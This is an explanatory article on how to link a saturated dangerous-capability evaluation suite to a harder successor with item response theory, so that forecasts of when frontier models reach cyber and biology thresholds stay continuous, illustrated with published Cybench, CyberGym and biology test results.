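# Linking a saturated dangerous capability suite to its harder successor for continuous forecasting

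## How a dangerous capability suite runs out of range

A dangerous capability suite is a set of tasks or questions, called items, that tests whether an AI model has abilities that could cause severe harm. Most suites cover one field, such as breaking into computer systems or giving practical help with biological weapons. Developers run these suites before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results help determine how strong a model's safeguards must be.

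Eventually the best models solve nearly everything in a dangerous capability suite. The suite is then saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate one strong model from another. Testers move on to a harder suite, the successor. Its percentages mean something different, so anyone following progress on the old suite can't keep tracking it without a link, a formula that converts positions on one suite's scale to positions on the other's. Educational testing met the same problem long before AI evaluation did, and most of the tools come from there.

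Continuity matters because of thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI has two for each field it tracks, High and Critical. Under its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. One way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. No test score is equivalent to these verbal descriptions. Developers attach indicative scores to individual suites, often the score of a strong human expert, and then use judgment.

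Safeguards take time to build, so forecasters try to predict when models will reach a dangerous capability threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* then announced that, after a few days of internal testing on an upcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed that it was. By then OpenAI had encrypted the saved copies of the model, extended its monitoring and paused internal work that did not yet comply with the new rules. Forecasters try to give more notice than that by plotting each model's result against its date, fitting a trend and extending it until it meets the threshold. This method works only while results still change when ability changes.

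### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage is awkward to extrapolate, since it cannot pass 100 and must slow down as it gets near. The two-parameter item response model, a standard tool for scoring exams, replaces it with positions on an open-ended scale. The model gives the chance P that a test-taker, here an AI model, solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability is the AI model's position on the scale, inferred from which items it solves, and difficulty is the item's position on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model solves it half the time. Discrimination, written a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. With a = 1, a model solves an item 73% of the time if it is one unit above the item, 88% if it is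 two units above, and 95% if it is three. With a = 2, a model one unit above the item solves it 88% of the time.

Calibrating a suite means estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the results of models run on it. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves them unchanged. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore conventions, and each calibration sets its own.

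The model assumes that a single ability underlies performance on every item, although a system may be strong at cryptography and weak at attacking web applications. It also makes no allowance for guessing, so it fits a four-choice quiz badly at the low end, where random guessing still scores 25% on average. The problem at the top of the range follows from the formula itself and would occur even if the formula were exactly right.

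### Why precision collapses near the ceiling

Let x be 1 if a model solves an item and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of that one result, as a function of ability, has the slope a(x − P). The variance of the slope is the item information:

I = a² × P(1 − P)

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. The calculation for 40 items of equal difficulty with a = 1, each attempted once, is as follows.

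| Share solved | P(1 − P) | Information from 40 items | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | no finite estimate |

On a 40-task suite, a one-unit gain in ability takes a model from 50% to 73%, which is nine more tasks. From 95%, the same gain adds a little over one task. From 99%, it adds a quarter of a task, which can't be observed in a single run. Adding more tasks of the same kind is a poor remedy, because at 99% a tester would need about 1,010 tasks to match the precision that 40 give at 50%.

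A perfect score doesn't give a finite estimate of a model's ability. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the predicted number of successes equals the observed number, and no finite ability predicts 40 successes out of 40. The likelihood keeps rising as ability rises. A statistician can get a finite estimate by assuming a prior distribution of abilities, but the upper end of the estimate then comes from that assumption.

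Real suites mix easy and hard items, so they saturate more gradually than the table suggests. Near saturation, almost all the remaining information comes from the few hardest tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the peculiarities of those tasks. The formula is also symmetrical, so a successor on which models score 5% measures them no better than an old suite on which they score 95%.

### The functional ceiling

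So far the ceiling has been 100%, but it is often lower because some items are broken: the answer key is wrong, a file is missing, or the grader rejects correct solutions. The functional ceiling is the highest score that a model can attain on the suite as it stands. Suppose that four of 40 items are impossible and a model solves the other 36. Its ability has no finite estimate, because it has solved every item that can be solved. But the formula, applied naively to its score of 90%, puts it 2.2 units above the items with a standard error of 0.53, which looks like a usable measurement.

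OpenAI found a flaw of this sort in OPQA, a test from its set on AI self-improvement. A review showed that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret, so the company dropped the test. HealthBench tests medical conversations rather than dangerous capabilities, but its scores show a similar plateau. GPT-5 scored 57.7 on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, several releases later, scored 57.0. Over the same releases, the score on a newer version for clinicians rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI concluded that the older test was approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models, at a little over half the maximum score.

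Scores may level off because the suite is saturated or because the models have stopped improving at the capability it measures. Distinguishing the two requires checking each failed item to see whether anyone could have passed it, which is slow.

### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

The best-documented case of a suite running out of range is Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Andy Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. Its 40 tasks come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which professionals break into deliberately vulnerable programs to recover a hidden string. Its designers chose recent tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, and used the time the first human team took to solve each one as a guide to how hard it was. According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), the hardest took expert teams nearly 25 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved five of the 40 tasks (12.5%)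 in 2024.

Less than two years later the suite was nearly finished. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an average success rate of 0.93 per attempt, up from 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. It had run 37 of the 40 tasks, leaving out three for reasons of infrastructure and time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. That model solved every task on every attempt, with ten attempts per task, on a subset of 35. (AI World's account has it solving all of them, which overlooks the five that Anthropic did not run.)

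The table below applies the item response model to these scores, with all tasks equally difficult, a = 1, and one attempt per task. These simplifications are crude but good enough to show the pattern.

| Model | Tasks run | Success per attempt | Ability above task difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
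| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 0.93 | 2.59 | 0.64 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 1.00 | no finite estimate | none |

Progress seems to slow when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 19 to a gain of 14, but seems to speed up when measured in units of ability, from 0.9 to 1.3. The standard error of the second ability gain is about 0.8, so the data can't show which step was larger. Even before any model reached 100%, Cybench could no longer show whether progress was speeding up, which is one of the first things a forecaster wants to know.

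How soon a suite saturates depends on the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6 scored about 100% when it had 30 attempts at each task and needed only one success. This measure, pass@30, saturates much earlier than the single-attempt rate, pass@1, because a model that solves a task only one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. A chart that mixes the two measures contains a jump that doesn't reflect a gain in capability.

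The grading also changed. The Mythos card notes that its Cybench scores may differ from earlier ones because Anthropic had found correct submissions that the grader marked wrong. With the grading fixed and the smaller subset of tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 instead of 0.93, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.89 instead of 0.79. For Opus 4.5, that is a shift of about 0.8 units of ability, nearly as large as the whole step from Sonnet 4.5. Some of the shift may come from the change of tasks. Still, much of the headroom that seemed to remain in February was probably grading error, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are tied at 1.00.

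A perfect score sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. Mythos Preview had 350 successes and no failures. If every attempt were independent, that would put its ability at least 4.8 units above the difficulty of the tasks, with 95% confidence. But repeated attempts at one task are far from independent, because a model suited to a task tends to succeed at it every time. Counting each task only once lowers the bound to 2.4 units.

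Anthropic drew this conclusion itself on both occasions. In February it wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression", referring to all its cyber tests. In April it called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and was considering whether to keep reporting results on such puzzles. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that his company had already found the public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells AI hacking services and has an interest in the claim, but the timing is plausible because its agents had extra training and human expertise behind them, and a suite runs out sooner when testers push the model harder.

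### Saturation in biology

Biology suites are also running out of range. The clearest case is a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down. OpenAI built it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published the questions. The 60 multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover all five stages of making a biological threat. The indicative threshold is 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-5.4 had scored 83.8%. In July 2026, the best GPT-5.6 model scored 84.1%, lower than the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggested that the test was saturated and that the difference was noise.

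The arithmetic supports OpenAI's point about noise. With 60 questions, a score near 84% has a sampling error of almost five points, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and the best GPT-5.6 model equals a fifth of a question. Refusals also inflate the score. Models trained for safety decline to answer some of these questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating what the model knows. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, so nearly a fifth of the questions measured its caution rather than its knowledge of biology. The Astra card describes the same effect on a larger scale. Some scores jumped, and OpenAI attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals.

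OpenAI made the same suggestion about a second test, TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 48.0%, also below GPT-5.5. Saturation is harder to accept here because a sound test measures best around that score. For the test to be saturated at 48%, models would have to be unable to answer about half of its questions for reasons other than difficulty, and OpenAI gave no evidence of that. A lack of progress would produce the same result. By September, OpenAI regarded two of its four biology tests for the High threshold as possibly saturated and was considering retiring them.

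Anthropic uses "saturated" more loosely. The Opus 4.6 card describes the company's automated biology tests for the next threshold up as "largely saturated", meaning that they could no longer show a model to be safely below it. Forecasters can keep using such a test after a safety team has stopped relying on it, because it may still measure differences between models. On a set of virology questions with images, experts average 22.1%, while Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. The test could no longer show that either model was safely below the threshold, but it still separated the two and left room for higher scores.

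The two kinds of failure tend to occur together, though, partly by design. Anthropic describes its rule-out tests as "early proxies of each threshold". They are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them cannot plausibly do that task. Models will therefore saturate such tests before reaching the threshold, just when the forecast matters most. The replacements are often less regular. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on expert questioning and on trials in which biologists worked with the model's help. In one trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and those using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than those using the older Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). The Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so no trend can be fitted to these results.

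### Old and new percentages on one chart

Replacing a saturated suite with a harder one breaks the trend in scores. Models had fully solved most of OpenAI's hacking puzzles, so OpenAI replaced them with 63 harder ones on which an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had a low success rate. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 96.7% on the new set. If the two sets were plotted together, scores would climb to the top, fall abruptly because the tasks changed, and climb again. The fall would be exaggerated for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI chose tasks that model often failed, and some of those failures were bad luck.

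A percentage score depends on both the model and the tasks, so it doesn't measure the model's skill alone. For example, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that in September 2026 Astra scored 100% on one software exploitation suite, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym.

Splicing two suites into one chart can make a more capable model look worse. CyberGym is a larger suite than Cybench, with 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on it and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, a clear improvement. But a forecaster who followed Cybench until February, when Opus 4.6 stood at 0.93, and switched to CyberGym in April would chart a fall of ten points, from 0.93 to 0.83. Anthropic was so worried about Mythos Preview's hacking ability that it withheld the model from general release.

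Subtracting a fixed number of points does not repair the chart, because the gap between the two suites differs by model. With the corrected grading, Opus 4.6 scored 33 points higher on Cybench than on CyberGym, while Mythos Preview scored only 17 points higher because its Cybench score could go no higher. Scores have to be converted on the ability scale, where equal distances mean the same thing at the top and in the middle. Even there, suites calibrated separately each have their own zero and unit, and neither suite alone contains the information needed to match them. Matching them requires either anchor items, which appear in both suites, or common models, which have taken both under the same conditions.

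## What the old and new suites must share

Analysts often put the zero of a suite's scale at the average difficulty of its items, a convention that *Linking and Equating* (2014) describes as "convenient but arbitrary". If an old suite and its successor measure the same ability, a straight line converts one scale to the other:

position on the new scale = A × position on the old scale + B

The slope A corrects for the size of the unit, and the shift B corrects for the position of zero. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way, with A = 1.8 and B = 32. Anyone can find both numbers by reading a thermometer of each kind in freezing water and then in boiling water. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), the National Research Council's guide to linking American school tests, uses the same analogy but warns that the temperature formula is exact, whereas testers can only estimate a link between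 two tests.

No amount of data can determine A and B unless the suites overlap. Suppose the old suite puts model M at 2 and the successor puts a different model, N, at 0. Each suite's zero is the average difficulty of its own items, and the units happen to be equal. If the successor's items are on average three units harder than the old ones, N is at 3 on the old scale and is stronger than M. If they are only one unit harder, N is at 1 and is weaker than M. Both cases predict the same results for every item anyone has run, because each result depends only on the gap between a model and an item in the same suite.

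Educational testers can do without an overlap by splitting a large population of candidates at random and giving each half a different test, so that any difference in average score reflects the tests rather than the candidates. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes that this takes larger samples than giving both tests to one group. Frontier AI models are too few and too different from one another for random splitting to work, so AI testers need an overlap.

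### Three linking designs

In an anchor-item design, older models have taken the old suite, newer models take the successor, and both groups attempt the anchors. The design assumes that each anchor has the same true difficulty and discrimination in both suites. The two calibrations give different estimates for the same anchors, and the analyst finds the A and B that align them. Nobody has to rerun the old models, so the design still works after they are no longer available.

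Anchors, the tasks that appear in both suites, take up room in the successor that harder tasks could have used. Testers must also keep them secret for longer, since a leaked solution makes an anchor easier for newer models. The anchors have to resemble both suites. If models had improved faster at cryptography than at other kinds of hacking, an anchor set made only of cryptography puzzles would make the newer models look stronger than they are. An anchor set is also usually shorter than the tests it connects, and so less reliable.

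With common models, each model's ability stays fixed across the two suites, so its positions on the two scales correspond. The analyst estimates A and B from these pairs of positions, using models at different ability levels. No item has to appear in both suites, so the successor can consist entirely of new, unpublished tasks. With enough models, the analyst can also check how closely results on the two suites agree, which is evidence about whether they measure the same ability.

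Here the expense is in the runs. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, gives an idea of the effort. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. The conditions have to match too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the software running it condensed earlier context instead of losing it. Even the model's name is not enough to identify it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was stronger, as it reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

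Testers can also use anchor items and common models together. The results then form one grid, with models as rows and items as columns, and the analyst can calibrate both suites at once. This keeps each anchor's difficulty and each common model's ability the same in both suites and puts all the estimates on a single scale, so the analyst doesn't need a separate A and B. Using both kinds of overlap has the drawbacks of each, but it lets testers check one against the other. If the successor appears three units harder based on the anchors but two units harder based on the common models, something is wrong. Perhaps an anchor has leaked, or the old models ran with different tools. With only one kind of overlap, testers could miss the error.

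Each design works best if testers plan it in advance. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, Costa (2026) recommends choosing common systems or common items from across the old score range and from several model families.

### Equating and weaker links

Equating is the strictest kind of link between two tests, making their scores interchangeable for any purpose. Moses lists six requirements for equating, which he treats as ideals that real tests seldom meet perfectly. The table below applies them to a deliberately harder successor.

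| Requirement | Meaning | Can a harder successor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both suites measure the same ability | Yes, if the kinds of task stay the same |
| Same conditions | Instructions, tools, time limits and scoring match | Sometimes, but longer tasks tend to need larger budgets |
| Equal and high reliability | Both suites measure equally precisely | No |
| Equity | At every level of ability, it makes no difference which suite a test-taker gets | No |
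| Population invariance | The link is the same whichever group of test-takers produced it | Possibly, and testers can check |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | Yes |

The two suites will not be equally reliable, because the successor is meant to measure strong models better than the old suite does. If each suite has 40 tasks with a discrimination of 1, and the successor's tasks are three units harder, then a model whose ability matches the difficulty of the successor's tasks has a standard error of 0.32 on the successor and 0.74 on the old suite.

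Test takers also won't be indifferent between two tests that differ in precision. The National Research Council repeats testers' lore that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it offers a better chance of a lucky score. A developer hoping to avoid extra safeguards has a similar incentive to choose the less precise suite. Suppose a threshold is set at the difficulty of the successor's tasks and a model's true ability is half a unit above it. The model has roughly a 5% chance of appearing below the threshold on the successor and roughly a 30% chance on the old suite.

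The straight-line link satisfies symmetry because its formula can be run backwards. An analyst can lose symmetry by accident by fitting an ordinary regression of new scores on old ones, because regression predictions shrink towards the average. Suppose that results on the two suites have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. The regression places a model that is 2 units above average on the old suite at 1.6 units above average on the new one. A second regression, from new to old, turns the 1.6 into 1.28. If a forecaster used regression as the link, strong models would seem to lose ability when they changed suites.

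Population invariance is harder to judge. Dorans and Holland point out in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000) that when two tests cannot be equated, the link between them may differ from one group of test-takers to another. The National Research Council describes how researchers linking North Carolina's state mathematics test to the national one had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Similarly, a link estimated from one developer's AI models may fail for another's.

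The closest educational parallel to a harder successor is a test for a higher school grade. The National Research Council ranks links between grades below equating but accepts that they can put scores on one scale if the tests cover the same subject. That is enough for a forecaster, who needs a continuous scale of ability rather than interchangeable percentages. However, conversion doesn't remove the larger error of the less reliable suite, which has to be reported with every converted score. If the successor tests something different, such as running a whole attack instead of solving single puzzles, the straight-line link is no longer justified. A forecaster can then only predict one score from the other, and the prediction may fail for new kinds of model.

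### Testing models rather than people

Common models, meaning models that take both suites, are a better option in AI evaluation than common candidates are in education. A frozen model is a saved copy whose internal weights no longer change, so it can take the new suite years after the old one and still be the same model, whereas a pupil would have changed in that time. Two of the main objections to giving people both tests are fatigue and hints that carry over from the first test to the second. Neither applies to a frozen model, because it does not get tired and testers can start every attempt without any memory of the previous one.

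But there are far fewer models than pupils. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight American reading tests using 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils each. An AI tester may have a few dozen models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies. That makes it hard to tell whether the link holds for other kinds of models.

Once a developer withdraws a model, outside testers can no longer run it on new tests, even if the developer has kept a copy. Costa suggests keeping a standing panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, and rerunning it on each new test. Existing METR measurements would be of little help, because none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a METR result.

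A model that is still available may be too weak on the successor to help link the two suites. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a compilation of public test results, includes scores from CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attack tasks built by the security company Irregular. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. A score of zero, like a perfect score, gives no finite estimate of ability. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark therefore could not help place the successor on the old suite's scale, even though both can be run on it.

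### How wide the usable overlap is

A common model is useful only if its score on each suite is far from both zero and the maximum. Limits of 10% and 90% are reasonable because, with 40 tasks and a discrimination of 1, they keep the standard error at about 0.53 or less. We can see how many models qualify by treating the tasks within each suite as equally hard, giving both suites the discrimination a, and making the successor harder by D units.

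Under the item response model, a model scores 90% when its ability is 2.2/a above the difficulty of the items, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. It scores 10% when it is the same distance below them. With zero at the difficulty of the old suite, the usable ranges are:

old suite: from −2.2/a to 2.2/a

successor: from D − 2.2/a to D + 2.2/a

The two ranges overlap between D − 2.2/a and 2.2/a, so:

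width of the band = 4.4/a − D

With a = 1 and D = 3, the band runs from 0.8 to 2.2 and is 1.4 units wide. A model at the bottom of the band scores 69% on the old suite and 10% on the successor. A model at the top scores 90% and 31%. If the best models gain 1.2 units a year, they cross the band in about 14 months.

| Successor harder by | Band width, a = 1 | Time to cross it at 1.2 units a year | Band width, a = 2 |
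|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.4 | 34 months | 1.2 |
| 2 units | 2.4 | 24 months | 0.2 |
| 3 units | 1.4 | 14 months | none |
| 4 units | 0.4 | 4 months | none |

High discrimination, though usually desirable in a test, narrows the band of overlap because each suite measures precisely over a shorter range. With a = 2, a successor three units harder has no usable overlap with the old suite. Mixing easy and hard items widens the band.

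The pace of 1.2 units a year is an illustration, and progress can be much faster. The rough Cybench estimates given earlier put Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.2 units above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about four months before it. At that speed, the best models would cross a band of 1.4 units in less than three months. But a common model does not have to be one of the best, and an older or open-weight model may still be inside the band when the leading models have saturated the old suite.

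The same arithmetic applies to anchor items, with the gap between model generations replacing the gap between suites. If newer models are G units more able than older ones, the items that both generations solve between 10% and 90% of the time lie in a band 4.4/a − G wide. With a = 1 and G = 3, good anchors are tasks that were hard for the older models, which solved them 10% to 31% of the time, and that the newer models solve 69% to 90% of the time. Easy tasks take little work to carry over, but newer models solve them every time, so they provide almost no information about the link.

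### What real successions had in common

METR's two suites share the most. Both measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the original suite, which had 170 tasks from three collections. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks from the same collections, so the suites probably share many tasks. Costa identified seven models with results on both versions.

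METR also avoids the problem of arbitrary zeros and units. It measures each task's difficulty by the time people need to complete it and fits each model separately against those times, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. An hour means the same in both suites, provided that the people timed are equally skilled. This resembles the educational method of using two random samples of candidates, except that the candidates here are paid experts. The drawback is that human times are noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A shared unit also doesn't guarantee matching results, as Costa found larger differences between models on the newer version.

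AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on both its narrow suite and its two cyber ranges, but under different conditions. The narrow suite consists of self-contained hacking tasks, while the ranges are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task on the narrow suite and up to 100 million on the ranges. It leaves the ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because there are only two of them, and it gives no formula for converting results between them and the narrow suite.

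The two versions of OpenAI's hacking contest set are more weakly linked. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model solved 59% of the professional-level puzzles in the original set, given 12 attempts at each. Three months later, the company reworked the set, adding recent puzzles and removing those that were trivial or uninformative. The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes this change and suggests that some of the original puzzles survived. Those puzzles could have served as anchors, but the card does not identify them or compare their results across the two sets. Models that took both sets are also hard to find. The GPT-5 card compares o3 with newer models, but its text does not make clear which set o3 took. Epoch AI's compilation has no model in both sets, because the original covers o3 and earlier models and the reworked one covers GPT-5 and later models.

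OpenAI picked the later set of 63 harder puzzles partly because GPT-5.3-Codex had failed them, so a link based on that model would make the successor look harder than it is. Testers should use one group of models to select the tasks and another to estimate the link.

OpenAI's own cyber ranges came closer to a sound design. In August 2025, OpenAI expanded them from two scenarios to five. It kept both original scenarios and reran two earlier models, o3 and ChatGPT agent, so the old and new suites shared both items and models. But nearly all the scores were zero. Without hints, ChatGPT agent solved one scenario once in 30 trials and failed the others every time. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 30 trials runs from 0.1% to 17%, which spans more than five units of ability when a = 1. OpenAI had earlier recorded no successes in 16 trials of the same model on that scenario, and the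 difference could easily be chance.

The next expansion had the opposite problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI kept four scenarios, dropped one and added four more. Codex-Max was the only model with results on the new scenarios. It passed two, partly solved a third and failed the fourth. It had also passed all four old ones, so it had no finite position on the old scale. Neither the AISI report nor these OpenAI system cards include a formal anchor-item link, with named shared items and an estimated slope and shift. OpenAI might have obtained a rough link by also running GPT-5-Codex on the new scenarios, since that model had passed two of the four old ones and so was not already at the ceiling.

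## Computing the link from anchor items

Each anchor item has two estimated difficulties, one from each suite's calibration, and the analyst works out the slope A and the shift B from these pairs. A forecaster usually has a trend and a threshold on the old scale already, so the useful direction is from new to old:

position on the old scale = A × position on the new scale + B

This reverses the direction of the earlier formula, so A and B take different values. The same A and B convert both difficulties and abilities. The analyst also divides each discrimination by A, which keeps each model's predicted chance of solving each item unchanged.

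In school testing, this is the second of three steps. Cook and Eignor's 1991 teaching module, *IRT Equating Methods*, describes them: choosing a design, putting both sets of item estimates on one scale, and working out which raw scores on the two tests are equivalent. (IRT stands for item response theory, the family of models that includes the two-parameter model.) A forecaster can stop after the second step because forecasting needs only positions on the ability scale.

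### Matching the mean and the spread

The simplest method, mean-sigma, chooses A and B so that the converted anchors have the same average and the same spread as on the old scale:

A = standard deviation of old anchor difficulties / standard deviation of new anchor difficulties

B = mean old difficulty − A × mean new difficulty

Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 shared items. The items' difficulties average 0.76 in the first calibration, with a standard deviation of 1.06, and 0.43 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.97. A is therefore 1.06 / 0.97 = 1.09, and B is 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29. Testers could compute A from discriminations or abilities instead, but they mostly use difficulties because those estimates are the most stable.

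Suppose an old hacking suite and its successor share five tasks. The difficulties of these tasks average 2.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.71. The slope is A = 0.85 / 0.71 = 1.2, and the shift is B = 2.0 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 2.6. A model at 1.0 on the successor's scale is therefore at 1.2 × 1.0 + 2.6 = 3.8 on the old scale. If the threshold is at 4.4 on the old scale and the best models gain 1.2 units a year, the model's developer is six months away from it.

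Some analysts prefer the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination. Fixing that discrimination at 1 in both calibrations gives the two scales the same unit, so the link is only a shift. The shift is the difference between the anchor items' average difficulties on the two scales, so A = 1 and B = 2.5. The same AI model's ability converts to 3.5, and the threshold is nine months away.

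| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Converted with A = 1.2, B = 2.6 | Converted with A = 1, B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The two links agree at the anchors' average and differ by 0.2 units for every unit away from it. The model is 1.5 units above that average, which explains the gap of 0.3 units, or three months. It is also harder to place than any anchor because it lies above the hardest one, which is at 0.5 on the new scale. Leading models will often lie above the anchors, because the tasks that older models could sometimes solve are the successor's easier ones. The choice of slope therefore has the largest effect on the leading models, which matter most to a forecaster.

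In the table, the shift-only link makes the easy anchors too hard and the hard anchors too easy, a sign that the units differ. With real estimates, random errors of a few tenths of a unit would hide a pattern that small. A second check is the mean-mean method, which sets A to the anchors' average discrimination on the new scale divided by their average on the old one. If the old average is 1.0, the new one should be about 1.2.

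Mean-sigma is a good first calculation because anyone can do it from a published list of difficulties. Its main weakness is that it gives a badly estimated anchor as much influence as a well-estimated one. Suppose hardly any old models solved the fifth task, and its old difficulty came out at 4.2 instead of 3.2. A rises to 1.65 and B to 3.02, and the model converts to 4.67. One poor estimate has turned a threshold six months away into one that the model has already passed. (A leaked anchor distorts the link in a similar way.)

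The same two formulas work for common models, with abilities in place of difficulties. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used them to link subsets of questions from five public benchmarks. It calibrated each subset separately, then aligned the subsets through the thousands of language models that had answered all the questions. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it used 3,467 models to link 50 subsets containing 5,600 questions in total.

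With fewer questions per model, errors in the abilities can distort the slope. Kumagai and Noguchi (2012) explain in *Estimation of Equating Coefficients Using Estimated Population Distribution in Common Examinees Designs* that measurement error adds to the spread of the estimated abilities, and may add more on one test than on the other. If the common models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.6 on both scales, A should be 1. But if the standard error is 0.5 on the old suite, which is close to its ceiling, and 0.35 on the successor, the estimated abilities will have standard deviations of about 0.78 and 0.69, and A will come out at about 1.12. An analyst can try to subtract the extra spread, but Kumagai and Noguchi found that an earlier correction of theirs sometimes gave inappropriate results too.

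### Matching the curves

A one-unit error in an anchor's difficulty may hardly change the calibration's predictions. With a discrimination of 1, a model at ability 1.0 has a 10% chance of solving an item of difficulty 3.2 and a 4% chance of solving one of difficulty 4.2. If most of the old models were near 1.0, their results would give little evidence about which difficulty is right. Curve-matching methods therefore compare predicted chances of success instead of difficulties.

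The analyst starts with trial values of A and B and uses them to convert each anchor's new difficulty and discrimination to the old scale. Each anchor then has two curves of success against ability, one from the old calibration and one converted from the new. A computer measures the gap between the curves at many abilities and adjusts A and B until the total is as small as possible. The two standard methods total the gaps differently:

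Haebara: sum over abilities of w × [sum over anchors of (old chance − converted chance)²]

Stocking-Lord: sum over abilities of w × [sum over anchors of old chance − sum over anchors of converted chance]²

The weight w is larger at abilities with more test takers. Haebara's method squares the gap for each anchor before adding. Stocking and Lord's method first adds the chances of solving each anchor, which gives the expected number of anchors solved, and then squares the difference between the two totals. At a given ability, one converted curve might be ten percentage points too high and another ten points too low. The errors cancel in the Stocking-Lord total, but they add 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to Haebara's. The Stocking-Lord method suits a tester who mainly wants total scores to agree. With only a handful of anchors, Haebara's is probably safer because the errors of two bad anchors can't cancel.

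*Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1982) compared its curve-matching method with mean-sigma on 12 administrations of the SAT college admissions test. Both methods worked well on the verbal data and most of the mathematics data. Curve matching did better where mean-sigma was unsatisfactory, especially for the discriminations.

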